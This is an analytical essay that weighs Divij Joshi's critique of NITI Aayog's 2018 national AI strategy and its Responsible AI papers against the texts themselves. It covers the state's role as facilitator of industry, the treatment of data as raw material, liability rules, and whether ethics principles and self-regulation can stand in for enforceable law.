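# Divij Joshi's critique of NITI Aayog's national AI strategy and Responsible AI principles

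## What did NITI Aayog propose, and who is Divij Joshi?

NITI Aayog is the Indian government's policy think tank. In June 2018 it published a discussion paper, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, under the slogan #AIforAll. Between 2020 and 2022 it followed this with a series of papers on "responsible AI", which set out seven ethical principles and some ways to put them into practice. Divij Joshi, an Indian lawyer and researcher, argues that the strategy and the later papers cast the state as a helper of private industry and treat data about Indians as raw material. He also objects that they rely on ethics and self-regulation to address harms, which lets firms set and police their own standards with no legal penalty for falling short. He argues that the people harmed need law they can enforce.

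The think tank's full name is the National Institution for Transforming India. It took over the advisory and research work of the Planning Commission, the central body that drew up India's economic and industrial policy until the government disbanded it. NITI Aayog cannot make binding rules. Ministries and Parliament make those, and the lead ministry on AI and data is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Joshi nonetheless thinks NITI Aayog's papers matter. In *AI governance in India* (2024), which contains his direct comments on NITI Aayog, he writes that the strategy informs much of current Indian policy-making on AI. He adds that the Department of Telecommunications drew on NITI Aayog's principles in 2020 in outlining an "AI Stack" of shared databases and software on which others could build.

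### The National Strategy of 2018

The strategy began with a budget speech. Business Standard's *Budget 2018* (2018) reported that Arun Jaitley, then finance minister, announced that NITI Aayog would start a national programme to direct India's AI efforts, including research and development. The programme is a single bullet point in the official summary, the Government of India's *Budget for Growth and Prosperity*, next to a plan for centres of excellence in robotics, AI and the internet of things. NITI Aayog interpreted the instruction broadly and started pilot projects with technology companies in areas such as farming and health, sought experts to work with, and began writing a strategy.

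The paper NITI Aayog published in June was meant to lay the groundwork for a national strategy, although its title promises the strategy itself. In the introduction, Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, called it a discussion paper and an "essential pre-read". He wrote that his staff had deliberately left out specifics such as cost and execution because the recommendations needed wider consultation first. The paper was therefore not settled government policy, but NITI Aayog (2025) still listed it first among the AI papers it discloses to the public under India's right-to-information law. In the acknowledgements, NITI Aayog thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, the industry body NASSCOM and Accenture, which it credits with a "special contribution" to production.

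The staff who wrote it started from the observation that commercial motives had driven most adoption of AI so far. They wanted a national strategy to weigh the greater good as well, and they chose five sectors in which they expected AI to do most for social needs:

- healthcare, to make good care easier to reach and afford;
- agriculture, to raise farmers' incomes and productivity and cut waste;
- education, to improve access and quality;
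- smart cities and infrastructure, to serve a growing urban population;
- transport, to make travel safer and ease congestion.

NITI Aayog used farming as its example of why government had to lead. It argued that private companies working alone would find the investment neither financially optimal nor efficient. It also hoped that India would become a "garage" and a "test-bed" for products that other developing countries could use. Joshi objects to the talk of a test-bed.

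NITI Aayog identified five barriers to AI in India. It said that too few people had expertise in AI; developers could not get usable data; computing and other resources cost too much, and awareness was low; privacy and security were weak, partly because India had no formal rules on anonymising data; and the organisations involved did not collaborate. NITI Aayog therefore saw a lack of regulation as part of what was holding AI back.

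The paper proposed two tiers of research institute to address the shortage of expertise. Centres of Research Excellence (CORE) would do basic research, and International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAI) would develop and deploy applications with private companies as partners. The paper also proposed a National AI Marketplace to address the shortage of data. Organisations would use this common platform to trade collected data, data labelling and finished models. NITI Aayog expected this trading to establish prices and show which approaches worked best.

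NITI Aayog's main institutional proposal on ethics was a consortium of Ethics Councils, one at each CORE, and it expected all the centres to follow standard practice. These councils would supervise researchers but would have no authority over a hospital or police force that bought an AI system from a vendor. Outside the research centres, NITI Aayog suggested data protection frameworks, sector-specific regulatory frameworks and the adoption of international standards, but it didn't draft any of them. In the table of contents, research and adoption have fourteen pages each, while ethics, privacy and security share six, which gives a rough idea of the priorities.

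### The Responsible AI papers

The strategy had recommended guidelines for responsible AI, and NITI Aayog produced a draft about two years later. It wrote *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), a set of slides, for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020 and accepted comments until 20 August. The draft already contained all seven principles under their current names.

A companion draft, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, followed on 18 November 2020. That date comes from *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, which complained that the public had only until 15 December to reply, less than the thirty days that government policy stipulates. The copy on NITI Aayog's website gives a later deadline, 15 January 2021. Both drafts carry a notice that their content does not necessarily reflect NITI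 Aayog's views, so they are good evidence of what its staff were considering but not of its settled position.

The final versions came out in 2021 as two parts of one "approach document", with the World Economic Forum as NITI Aayog's partner on both. NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), published in February, is Part 1. Its authors worked from cases of harm in India and abroad, such as an American system for allocating healthcare that discriminated against Black patients. They separated harms to people about whom a particular system makes decisions from wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. They then derived their principles from the Indian Constitution, relying on the Supreme Court's doctrine of "constitutional morality", which holds that the values of the Constitution override prevailing social morality where the two conflict. The seven principles, in condensed form,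 are these:

1. Safety and reliability: AI should work as intended, under monitoring throughout its life, and people who suffer unexpected harm should have somewhere to complain and a route to compensation.
2. Equality: AI systems must treat people alike when their circumstances are alike in the respects relevant to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of who they are, or deepen divisions of religion, race, caste, sex, descent or place of birth or residence. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to contest it.
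4. Privacy and security: AI should keep the data used to train it private and secure, with access for authorised people only.
5. Transparency: developers should record how a system is designed and how it works, and open that record to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible".
6. Accountability: everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying a system must be responsible for their actions. They should assess its risks and impact, set up audits and provide a channel for grievances.
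7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and should not disturb social harmony.

These principles are more specific than many lists of AI ethics principles, mainly because they repeatedly call for redress. Part 2, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), restated them in a table that August. It kept the general statements but dropped the sentences on compensation, grievances and impact assessment, perhaps only to keep the table short.

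Part 1 said its sequel would cover enforcement. The sequel had a milder title, *Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI*. In it, Satish and Syal divided the work among government, private companies and research institutions. They wanted regulation in proportion to the risk of harm and proposed an advisory Council for Ethics and Technology to help existing regulators.

NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), the third paper in the series, covers facial recognition and was released in November 2022 as a draft, open for comment until the end of that month. It was the first trial of the principles on a real system, Digi Yatra, a Ministry of Civil Aviation programme that lets passengers pass through Indian airports by face verification instead of paper documents. NITI Aayog thanked the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a research group, as its "knowledge partner", and credited two of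 its own staff with contributing to the writing. It then reissued the text as a white paper, *Responsible AI for All* (2024), with a disclaimer that places responsibility for the findings and opinions entirely on Vidhi, which makes it harder to treat the paper as NITI Aayog's own view.

### Joshi and the two texts

Joshi graduated in law from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore in 2016 and joined a litigation practice in Bombay before moving into policy research, according to his contributor biography on Bot Populi, *Divij Joshi*. He was a research fellow at Vidhi years before it prepared the facial recognition paper, and he held a Mozilla Foundation technology policy fellowship in 2019–20, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Divij Joshi*.

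The fellowship produced the AI Observatory, a public catalogue and analysis of more than seventy automated decision-making systems used by Indian public agencies. An automated decision-making system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, whether or not it uses machine learning. The Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the project quoted Joshi as saying that governments were building these systems in "a regulatory vacuum". He formed that view by studying software already in use, some time before he published his criticism of the strategy.

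According to CSaP's *Divij Joshi*, a Cambridge profile, he then moved to University College London for a doctorate in law under Michael Veale, and led research on how to hold public bodies' algorithms to account, for a joint project of the Open Government Partnership and two research groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. He finished the doctorate in 2026. His thesis examined how digital platforms and the conversion of daily life into data are changing how India is governed, which is the theme of the 2024 article on a larger scale. POINT's *Divij Joshi*, a speaker's page from a Bosnian conference, gives his current post as Research Fellow in Digital Societies at ODI Global, a London think tank. POINT listed him for a panel titled "When Big Tech Becomes the State".

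Joshi makes the critique in two texts. The article, "AI governance in India – law, policy and political economy", appeared in June 2024. Joshi calls its approach genealogical, meaning that it traces how people came to see an issue in a particular way, to show that they could have seen it differently. For example, one of the five barriers is that Indian developers lack access to data. An economist might try to measure that shortage, while a genealogist would ask how information about people came to be seen as something an industry could lack, and who gains when officials describe it that way.

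That last question belongs to political economy, the other half of Joshi's method. He treats laws and policy papers as helping to form economic power, and he interprets them using a theory of "informational capitalism", an economic system in which firms profit by collecting and analysing information about people. He takes the idea from the sociologist Manuel Castells and the legal scholar Julie Cohen.

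Joshi argues that even vague discussion papers can make some arrangements look natural and others unthinkable. He concedes that many of the papers he studies might be dismissed because they are heavy with jargon and contain almost nothing about how to carry out their proposals. But he says their effect becomes visible when they are read alongside the bills, data policies and government contracts of the same years. This is a reasonable defence of reading them closely, though his sources limit what he can prove. He uses published policy, legislation and other scholars' research, without interviews or drafting records. He can therefore show what officials wrote and took for granted, but he can less easily establish their motives or how far their words caused what followed.

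Joshi describes his argument as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive". He ends with a short agenda that includes more democratic participation in technology policy and reorienting administrative, constitutional, data protection and competition law, but he does not develop it there.

Most of the article is about Indian AI policy in general, especially MeitY's data policies. It discusses NITI Aayog in only two paragraphs and a few sentences elsewhere. After the National Strategy, Joshi discusses a "roadmap" called *Responsible AI for All*, which he dates to 2022, but the document is hard to identify. The title and year match the facial recognition paper, while his description of a general vision for governing AI that balances innovation against risk fits the two parts from 2021 at least as well. He later refers to "these documents", so his criticism is best read as aimed at the series.

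The other text is *Automated Administration*, a chapter that the Centre for Law and Policy Research published in September 2022, almost two years before the article. It is an ordinary legal analysis in which Joshi applies the rules of administrative law to three government software systems. Under these rules, Indian courts review whether a public authority acted within its powers, reasonably and by a fair procedure. One of the systems allocates and examines income tax assessments, another removes duplicate names from the electoral rolls, and the third looks for fraud in a public health insurance scheme. The chapter contains much of the legal detail that the article's closing agenda lacks.

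## What does Joshi say about the roles given to the state and to industry?

In *AI governance in India*, Joshi argues that NITI Aayog's National Strategy called for the government to help firms without competing with them or regulating them much, and offered them India as a place to experiment. Most of the words he relies on are in the strategy, but some mean less in context than he suggests, and he leaves out NITI Aayog's arguments for state leadership.

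Joshi bases his reading on the theory of informational capitalism. Castells used the word "informationalism" for a technological paradigm that expands people's capacity to process and communicate information. Cohen described how firms exploit that capacity by using knowledge, culture and networked technology to extract surplus value. This includes consumer surplus, the gap between what a buyer would have paid and what she does pay. A shop that knows enough about a customer to guess her limit can raise the price towards it, turning that surplus into profit.

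Joshi argues that firms that make money from data need a constant supply of information about people and their surroundings, so surveillance has to become acceptable, generally at the expense of privacy and autonomy. He thinks the Indian state does much to make it acceptable. The state built Aadhaar, the biometric identity system, and it uses law, industrial policy and infrastructure spending to create markets that depend on data.

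### The state as facilitator

NITI Aayog wanted to use AI in sectors such as healthcare and education, which the Indian state has traditionally controlled closely. Joshi says it nonetheless saw the state as a "facilitator" for private enterprise. He also finds in the strategy two standard concerns of liberal economic policy, that public investment may "crowd out" private spending and that regulation may discourage innovation.

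The first two phrases come from the chapter on what government should do, where NITI Aayog wrote that the government should be "mindful of not crowding out the private sector". Its role should therefore be "one of a facilitator, an active promoter and wherever required, of an owner". Joshi mentions the facilitator but leaves out the owner. Yet NITI Aayog wanted the state to own a public computing platform for AI researchers, called AIRAWAT. The government launched it in 2023, according to a 2024 chapter on India by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The government put the machine in a central facility instead of renting commercial capacity, to avoid depending on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

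Joshi also gives more weight than NITI Aayog did to crowding out, in which public spending displaces private investment, for instance by pushing up interest rates. NITI Aayog mentioned the danger in one clause and did not argue that it was likely. It also printed a box of lessons from other countries, taken from an Accenture report, in which the lesson from China was the opposite, that public investment "helps drive private investment".

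Joshi's criticism is better supported on regulation. NITI Aayog wanted a data protection framework that would protect rights "without stifling innovation", so it did see a possible conflict. But it feared badly designed regulation more than regulation itself. It counted the lack of clear rules among the barriers to AI and endorsed an expert committee's principles for a data protection law, including deterrent penalties.

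Joshi's account fits least well with the passages on why India should have a strategy at all. In the foreword, Kant called for "sustained government intervention" in farming and wrote that social goods should guide India's approach, "rather than maximisation of topline growth", meaning growth in revenue. Later in the paper, NITI Aayog asked for large interventions "primarily led by the government, with private sector providing able support". It supported this with a standard market-failure argument, saying that in farming and healthcare the benefits of AI to society far outweigh the returns to the firm that invests, so firms left to themselves will invest too little. Joshi acknowledges that NITI Aayog wanted to steer AI towards social needs, but he doesn't discuss this argument.

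Still, a government can lead by paying while firms decide how to spend the money, and NITI Aayog's plan for the applied research centres (the ICTAIs) looks much like that. The government and companies would give each centre 2 to 5 billion rupees in seed funding for its first five years, and the companies could become part-owners. A central body with a majority of independent private-sector managers would choose which centres to fund. The centres would pick their ambitious "moonshot" projects "with no intervention of any government agency". To attract companies, the government would try to offer them high-quality training data and computing power, and let them count their spending towards their corporate social responsibility budgets. Joshi doesn't cite this plan, but it is better evidence for his reading than the word "facilitator".

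### Playground, garage and test-bed

Joshi's most serious charge is that NITI Aayog offered India's population to the technology industry for experiments. He takes the word "playground" from the strategy, where NITI Aayog wrote that India "provides a perfect 'playground' for enterprises and institutions globally". The passage, under the heading "AI Garage for 40% of the world", gives the example of a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis early, which developers could refine in India and then take to South East Asia or Africa.

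The two metaphors give Indians different roles. A garage is where inventors build things, and NITI Aayog expected Indian IT companies to do much of the building. A playground is open to anyone, and the word "globally" makes clear that this includes foreign firms. Joshi's reading fits the playground metaphor much better.

Joshi's paraphrase of the test-bed passage is less accurate. He writes that the strategy "explicitly calls for the population of India" to be an experimental test-bed. Kant wrote in the foreword that "India's scale and opportunity landscape provides the ideal test-bed" for sustainable and scalable solutions, and a later passage calls India "the best possible test bed" for inclusive AI in healthcare, education or agriculture. Neither passage describes the population as the test bed, so "explicitly" is wrong. The claim is still a reasonable inference, because India's scale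 is largely its population, and refining a tuberculosis test in India requires trying it on Indian patients.

Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, had objected to the same phrase in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* in 2018. They welcomed the strategy overall, but India had no comprehensive privacy law and had not settled how to regulate AI, so they warned of harm from "using Indians as test subjects for technologies whose effects are unknown". A good privacy law and a sound regulatory framework would meet most of this objection but less of Joshi's. He also objects to an economy in which firms profit by turning people's lives into data, and firms could still do that with people's consent.

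There is still a case for testing AI in India. *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy* (Aneja, 2019) describes how the Manipal Hospitals Group used IBM's Watson to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. Physicians saw a strong risk of misdiagnosis because IBM had trained the system on data from American patients. If nobody tests AI on Indians, Indian patients may get systems that don't work well for them. The terms of the testing therefore matter, such as who consents and who pays when a trial goes wrong. NITI Aayog set no such terms in the passage on the playground and the garage.

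### Data as raw material

Joshi says NITI Aayog presumed that AI companies would find "rich and inexpensive 'raw material'" in data about citizens. The strategy does use the phrase "raw material (data)", but in a complaint that data is scarce for small firms, which struggle to enter the market because a few large companies hold most of the usable data. NITI Aayog also thought that those who sold data informally were probably "substantially underpaid". Joshi's paraphrase obscures this concern about market power.

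The strategy supports Joshi's larger point that officials treat data about people as an input to production. Its proposed National AI Marketplace would supply that input. NITI Aayog thought the government was not equipped to build such marketplaces and should write "enabling regulations" so that private operators could, though the government might begin the work itself. Its example was a diagnostic centre that held medical scans but could not build a predictive model from them. A formal market would give the centre a reason to clean up the scans and sell them to a firm that could.

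NITI Aayog presented this as an improvement in privacy. It said companies were already trading data informally, with no mechanism to ensure that the people concerned had given permission. In a formal market, the centre would need its patients' consent, and patients might eventually be paid. That argument is fair but limited. In the same chapter, NITI Aayog observed that a health dataset and an education dataset covering the same million people are worth more together than separately because of the connections between them. A market that prices data well would therefore reward linking records, which also reveals more about each person and is one of the things that make data dangerous to the people in it.

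The data may also be poorer than its promoters hope. Aneja pointed out that Indian datasets on health and employment were fragmented, unrepresentative or out of date. Women made up less than 30% of India's internet users, and only 14% of women in rural India owned a mobile phone. Systems built on such data would be least reliable for many of the people "AI for All" was supposed to reach.

### Who helped to write the papers

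Joshi argues from what the policy papers contain and does not discuss who contributed to them. The acknowledgements are separate evidence of that. In the 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog thanked Nvidia, Accenture and others from industry, along with a few technologists from research institutes and a start-up, but no organisation of patients, farmers or workers. In Part 1 of *Responsible AI* (2021), which sets out the principles, NITI Aayog thanked its partner, the World Economic Forum, and acknowledged legal inputs "enabled by Microsoft". The 2021 list is broader than the 2018 one and includes Google, academics, the engineering body IEEE, the Vidhi Centre, several ministries and the Reserve Bank of India.

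Some of the contributions are visible in the 2018 text. NITI Aayog copied its appendix explaining AI from a McKinsey guide and credited McKinsey for its review of other countries' strategies. Its estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035 comes from Accenture. The box that specifies AIRAWAT credits Nvidia, and the AI Now Institute reports that the machine the government eventually launched runs on Nvidia chips.

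Companies with products or advice to sell had access to the people drafting the strategy, and they supplied some of its facts and at least one specification. Acknowledgements can't show which recommendations the companies proposed, or what NITI Aayog would have written without them. Nvidia's chips dominated AI computing anyway, and the government might well have bought them whoever had drafted the box. NITI Aayog itself disclosed the companies' access and contributions.

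### From policy papers to data law

To explain why the state came to value data so highly, Joshi starts with outsourcing. Indian IT companies grew by doing labour-intensive information work for foreign clients. When global platforms and data analysis became the profitable part of the business, much of the profit from processing information was made outside India. Officials responded by claiming sovereignty over data and arguing that India should benefit from information generated in the country. Joshi traces the comparison of data with oil to a 2019 draft e-commerce policy and follows the idea through a series of bills and policies, mostly from MeitY.

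The Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 came out of an expert committee that had recommended storing Indians' personal data in India. Joshi says the purpose was to let the government take this data to develop a domestic AI industry. The bill also allowed the government to acquire "non-personal" data to target services better. Such data falls outside the legal definition of personal data and includes records stripped of names and other identifying details.

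In 2020 a committee led by the technology entrepreneur Kris Gopalakrishnan proposed a separate framework that would make non-personal data a commodity firms could trade. The AI Now Institute quotes the committee as wanting "a modern framework for creation of economic value from use of data". Under a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy in 2022, public authorities would share their databases with researchers and start-ups. Joshi reads the draft as a plan to open government data to private profit. The AI Now Institute also saw a problem in having the same office run the sharing platform, set its standards and audit it.

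Joshi says the government withdrew the 2019 bill on the grounds that it would hurt data-based innovation. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. Joshi thinks the Act substantially weakens people's rights over their data, and he objects that it exempts various kinds of government processing and lets the central government add exemptions. The AI Now Institute makes similar criticisms and adds that the Act requires companies to disclose little about how they use people's data. The institute cites one commentator's view that the Act is really a data processing law.

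This sequence is good evidence that officials kept returning to one idea of what data is for. It is weaker evidence of NITI Aayog's influence, since another body wrote most of these texts and the 2020 framework and 2022 policy were only proposals. The idea is still current. Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reported in November that Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, had compared data with the raw cotton India exported under colonial rule and bought back as finished cloth. Raghavan objects that the manufacturing happens abroad. Joshi would object wherever it happened, if the companies profited at the expense of people's privacy. As critics of India's "light-touch" regulation argue in BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026), the country has yet to decide how to govern data for social good.

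### A facilitator that keeps control

Joshi concludes that neoliberalism, the preference for markets over state direction, can't fully explain Indian AI policy. One would not expect a state that leaves things to the market to require that data stay in India, where the government can take it. India's constitution and politics commit it to a developmental welfare state, which at least notionally requires some central planning. The state therefore helps private firms but keeps control over which databases are available, who may use them and which technical protocols become standard. Joshi tentatively suggests that it could use these controls to favour Indian capital over the global giants.

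This makes his position more plausible than the "facilitator" claim alone, and it fits parts of the strategy that he doesn't discuss. For example, NITI Aayog suggested that companies in India "may be mandated to share their data for social good", such as travel records that would help city planners.

The AI Now Institute also finds that the government both helps and controls firms. Joshi objects that ethics and self-regulation spare firms from being regulated by law. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of ethics and safety also helps the government control firms. In its main example, from 2024, Google's Gemini model generated controversial statements about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and MeitY then issued an advisory that AI models needed explicit government permission before release to Indian users. Indian models with obvious flaws had not attracted the same scrutiny.

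The two complaints are compatible, because a firm usually has to do little to meet a vague standard with no legal procedure behind it, but a minister can still invoke that standard when a chatbot embarrasses the government. But the advisory is a weaker example than it first looked. According to *Towards AI sovereignty* (2025), an article in the African Journal of Information and Communication, it was not meant to be legally binding, and the government dropped the permission requirement after fifteen days of criticism. The article describes policy that reacts to political interests and often changes direction, which is quite different from a strategy of control. The AI Now Institute's agreement with Joshi is also not wholly independent, since its chapter cites his AI Observatory and he led research for a project the institute helped convene.

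Later events give mixed support to Joshi's suggestion about Indian capital, because the state has facilitated foreign capital as well. The AI Now Institute reported that the minister responsible for the planned India Datasets Platform said only Indian start-ups would have access to it, the kind of preference Joshi had in mind. In February 2026, however, the government announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, reports both this and a plan by the Indian conglomerate Reliance to invest 110 billion dollars in AI infrastructure over seven years. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* notes that India, after years of asserting data sovereignty, used its AI summit to court investment from the big technology companies.

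## Why does he think ethics principles and self-regulation are not enough?

Joshi thinks that ethics principles and self-regulation leave the people AI harms without anyone they can hold to account. He argues this in a few sentences of *AI governance in India*, some about NITI Aayog and others about Indian AI policy in general. Put in order, the argument is:

1. Officials admit that AI can do harm, for example through discrimination and loss of privacy.
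2. They treat these harms as distant possibilities, to deal with once they become more tangible.
3. They prescribe ethics and self-regulation where they could have created legal duties.
4. Such schemes give firms too little reason to answer for harm or put it right.
5. So people whom AI harms have no clear legal recourse.

### Did NITI Aayog treat the harms as distant?

NITI Aayog admitted the harms in the National Strategy, warning that existing data may contain biases that have grown stronger over time and that most AI systems are black boxes whose workings nobody can explain.

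Joshi says NITI Aayog's later papers present risks to rights as "distant scenarios of unknown/unknowable risk". He is wrong about how the papers describe the harms. The *Working Document* (2020), NITI Aayog's draft on principles, lists privacy, unfair discrimination and unclear accountability as direct effects on citizens subject to a particular system. Part 2 refers to "documented risks" that India's inequality, digital divide and low awareness would make worse.

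NITI Aayog put off legislation. Its *Working Document*, a later draft on enforcement, noted that India had little private investment in AI and that nobody yet fully understood the local risks. It concluded that voluntary self-regulation might be a good starting point, which "may evolve as the risks become clear". In Part 2, NITI Aayog wrote that legislation "may be needed" as high-risk uses mature. Its example was the growing use of biometrics and of algorithms in predictive policing, which the existing law on electronic evidence did not cover.

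So a narrower version of Joshi's claim still holds. NITI Aayog knew that the harms were already happening and still left much of the binding law for later. Waiting can be reasonable when it produces better rules, but people whom the software misjudges suffer in the meantime.

### What NITI Aayog wanted from the law

Joshi writes that Indian policies rarely make "an unequivocal call" for regulation or enforceable rights. The privacy pages of the National Strategy are an exception. NITI Aayog recommended seven measures there, including a data protection law and separate frameworks for particular sectors. Only one of the seven was self-regulation, in which developers would use assessment tools to manage privacy risks. NITI Aayog also wanted India to compare its privacy law with foreign ones, and it singled out French law for giving people a right to an explanation when a public authority uses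 an algorithm to make a decision.

The pages on liability are a much better target, though Joshi doesn't discuss them in the article. NITI Aayog floated four rules there. Suppose that a hospital's diagnostic software misses a patient's tumour:

- NITI Aayog preferred a negligence test to strict liability. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Under a negligence test she would, which is hard if the system is a black box.
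- "Safe harbours" would limit or remove the developer's liability if it had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the product.
- Each party at fault would owe only its own share of the damages. If the developer went bankrupt, the patient could not recover that share from the hospital.
- Nobody could sue over speculative damage or the fear of future damage. That might exclude people whose medical records had leaked but who had not yet lost anything.

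NITI Aayog said the negligence test involved self-regulation because developers would assess the possible damage themselves at every stage. It wanted less argument about blame and more effort to find the component that failed, as happens after air accidents. That aim is sensible, and strict liability might well discourage firms from offering useful medical tools. But finding the faulty component doesn't compensate the patient, and in aviation, public investigators with legal powers look for the fault. Together, the four rules would have left much of the risk with the person harmed. Joshi contrasts law with self-regulation, but these rules would have been law and would still have mostly protected firms.

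### The advisory council and the ethics committees

The November 2020 draft on enforcing the principles contained few enforcement measures. It mainly proposed an oversight body, the Council for Ethics and Technology, which would update the principles, conduct research, clarify what counts as responsible behaviour, provide tools and education, coordinate regulators and represent India abroad. NITI Aayog's staff reasoned that existing regulators were best placed to enforce rules, so the council would only advise.

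The draft's strictest proposals were for AI systems bought by public bodies. Staff suggested that an ethics committee could review a system before purchase and stay responsible for it while it was in use. The committee would include a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone from the community the system affected. It would recommend whether to approve the system, keep a record of each review, protect whistleblowers and make sure people had an affordable way to complain. Staff generally wanted self-regulation for private firms, but said the government might make compliance mandatory for uses that could seriously harm individuals. Depending on the risk, a firm would either declare its own compliance or submit to an independent audit.

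In Part 2, published in August 2021, NITI Aayog said only that the government might set up something similar to an expert advisory committee, depending on the project, and it warned against adding "more regulatory layers" to public procurement. It dropped the detailed terms on whistleblowers and complaints. It kept the council as an independent body with a wider membership, from computer scientists to environmental and national security experts. The council could help ministries draft legislation and write model guidelines, but it had no power to investigate or fine firms, or to hear complaints from people harmed by AI systems.

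Part 2 was firmer in other ways. NITI Aayog said the government should consider closer scrutiny and mandatory responsible practices where a system could violate fundamental rights or was highly likely to cause harm. It wanted the same for AI that public bodies buy. It reserved self-regulation for low-risk uses, though it thought firms might need supporting arrangements for accountability, transparency and complaints even there. This differs from the "largely non-interventionist, self-regulatory approach" that Joshi describes, although nearly all of it is what the government "may" or "should consider" doing.

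His one quotation on this point comes from Part 2, though he dates his source to 2022. He quotes NITI Aayog as saying that AI development "may be done in collaboration with multi-disciplinary stakeholders to ensure adherence". NITI Aayog was describing a stopgap, since the sentence begins "Until the necessary guidelines are in place". Without those words, the collaboration sounds like NITI Aayog's whole plan for making firms follow the principles. Joshi also leaves out "where feasible", which would have helped his argument by showing that the request was even weaker.

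Joshi's criticism fits MeitY better than it fits Part 2. He reports that four expert committees set up by the ministry praised ethical compliance, non-binding guidelines and self-regulation as the key to innovation. His argument therefore has more support as a claim about Indian AI policy in general.

### What civil society groups said about the drafts

Indian digital-rights groups had made similar criticisms in 2020. *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, 2020), written for the Centre for Internet and Society in response to the July draft, praised NITI Aayog for deriving its principles from the Constitution, whereas earlier policy documents had paid "lip service" to vaguer ideas such as ethical AI. Joshi's description of Indian policy as ethics in place of rights misses this constitutional basis. Still, the seven principles were not themselves legal rights,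 and nobody could have taken a firm to court for breaching one.

Mohandas and colleagues also found that NITI Aayog had given no thought to holding private companies accountable, especially when they run public services in partnership with the state. They wanted contracts to specify who is liable, how often auditors inspect the system, and whether the developer must reveal its source code if someone challenges the algorithm in court. They accepted that India already had some accountability law, such as the Consumer Protection Act, but thought AI needed its own framework. They also wanted NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium on uses that could do serious harm and whose effects nobody could predict, as in policing and the courts, but Part 2 did not include one.

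The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital-rights group, responded to the enforcement draft in *Going beyond hashtags*. It asked for more concrete principles, robust regulation of the private sector and risk-based restrictions on some uses, and also commented on the extent of the oversight body's role. SFLC.in came closest to Joshi's conclusion. It said the proposed body would work in a "regulatory vacuum", and that the draft left unclear what remedies a citizen would have against an AI system that harmed her.

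Joshi writes that self-regulation takes the place of mechanisms that give "clear recourse", which is a more careful claim than saying that someone harmed by AI would have no recourse. They could still try to use contract, negligence or consumer protection law, since self-regulation doesn't repeal any of these. But it is hard to know which law applies, whom to sue and how to prove what the software did.

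### Do voluntary schemes work?

Joshi's argument depends most on his claim that voluntary schemes fail, but he offers the least evidence for it. He writes of an "emerging critical consensus" that ethics schemes have been largely ineffective because they create too little incentive for accountability and redress, and cites one work, by Le Bui and Noble (2020). He also notes that large technology companies often promote the ethical model, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the model fails. He doesn't test the claim on Indian cases, for example by examining a firm that adopted principles and ignored them, or by comparing a sector that has binding rules with one that doesn't.

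The best defence of voluntary measures in India comes from Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer who wrote a 2025 paper on AI self-regulation for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university. He interviewed more than a dozen anonymous experts for it. He discloses an interest in the question: he used to lead public policy for Google in India, is a non-resident fellow at NITI Aayog, and consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings.

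Part of the defence of self-regulation is that AI carries different risks in a hospital than in a bank, and these risks change quickly. In Part 2, NITI Aayog argued that one set of detailed rules for every use was not feasible, and that India already had regulators who knew their own sectors. Mohanty adds that firms know their products better than officials do. If firms publish what they test and what goes wrong, the government learns where binding rules are needed, and its few specialists can concentrate on the most dangerous uses. A rule written too early might miss the problem and still be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups.

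Firms may also have reasons of their own to behave well. NITI Aayog cited a survey by the industry body NASSCOM in which 88% of respondents saw a need to address AI ethics in managing their risks. NITI Aayog also argued that trustworthy products sell better. Mohanty reports an unspoken understanding that the government is watching and will legislate if voluntary efforts fail. Some of the experts he draws on would extend self-regulation even to high-risk uses, because a scandal there would damage a firm's reputation more.

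This is a serious case, but NITI Aayog and Mohanty, who make it, concede much of what Joshi needs for his argument. In a table in Part 2, NITI Aayog noted that "lack of consequences reduces incentive for responsible action". Mohanty writes that self-regulation is "unlikely to work" without adequate market incentives. He gives NITI Aayog's principles as an example of the kind of scheme that puts the least pressure on firms, because nobody outside the firm checks compliance.

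Mohanty's remedy also moves towards law. He thinks financial incentives are probably the most important, and suggests making voluntary commitments a condition of winning government contracts. But he defines self-regulation as something firms join without compulsion and no court can enforce, whereas a promise in a public contract is normally enforceable, at least by the government. Some executives he interviewed saw this risk and said they would take part only if the commitments stayed purely voluntary.

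Joshi's article suggests two further replies but doesn't fully develop them. First, he is concerned with "structural harms", which arise from the way a whole market uses data. If every lender buys similar credit-scoring software, each can follow its own ethics code while the same people are refused everywhere. Second, much Indian AI makes decisions for the state. Reputation and competition protect people much less there, because someone whose welfare claim is rejected by an algorithm can't take it to another government the way a customer who distrusts a bank's software can change banks.

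He doesn't answer the argument about timing. He doesn't say which duties the law should impose first, or how lawmakers could write good ones before they understand the technology. He also doesn't rule out voluntary measures alongside law, a combination that many of the civil society experts in Mohanty's account want.

### The 2025 guidelines

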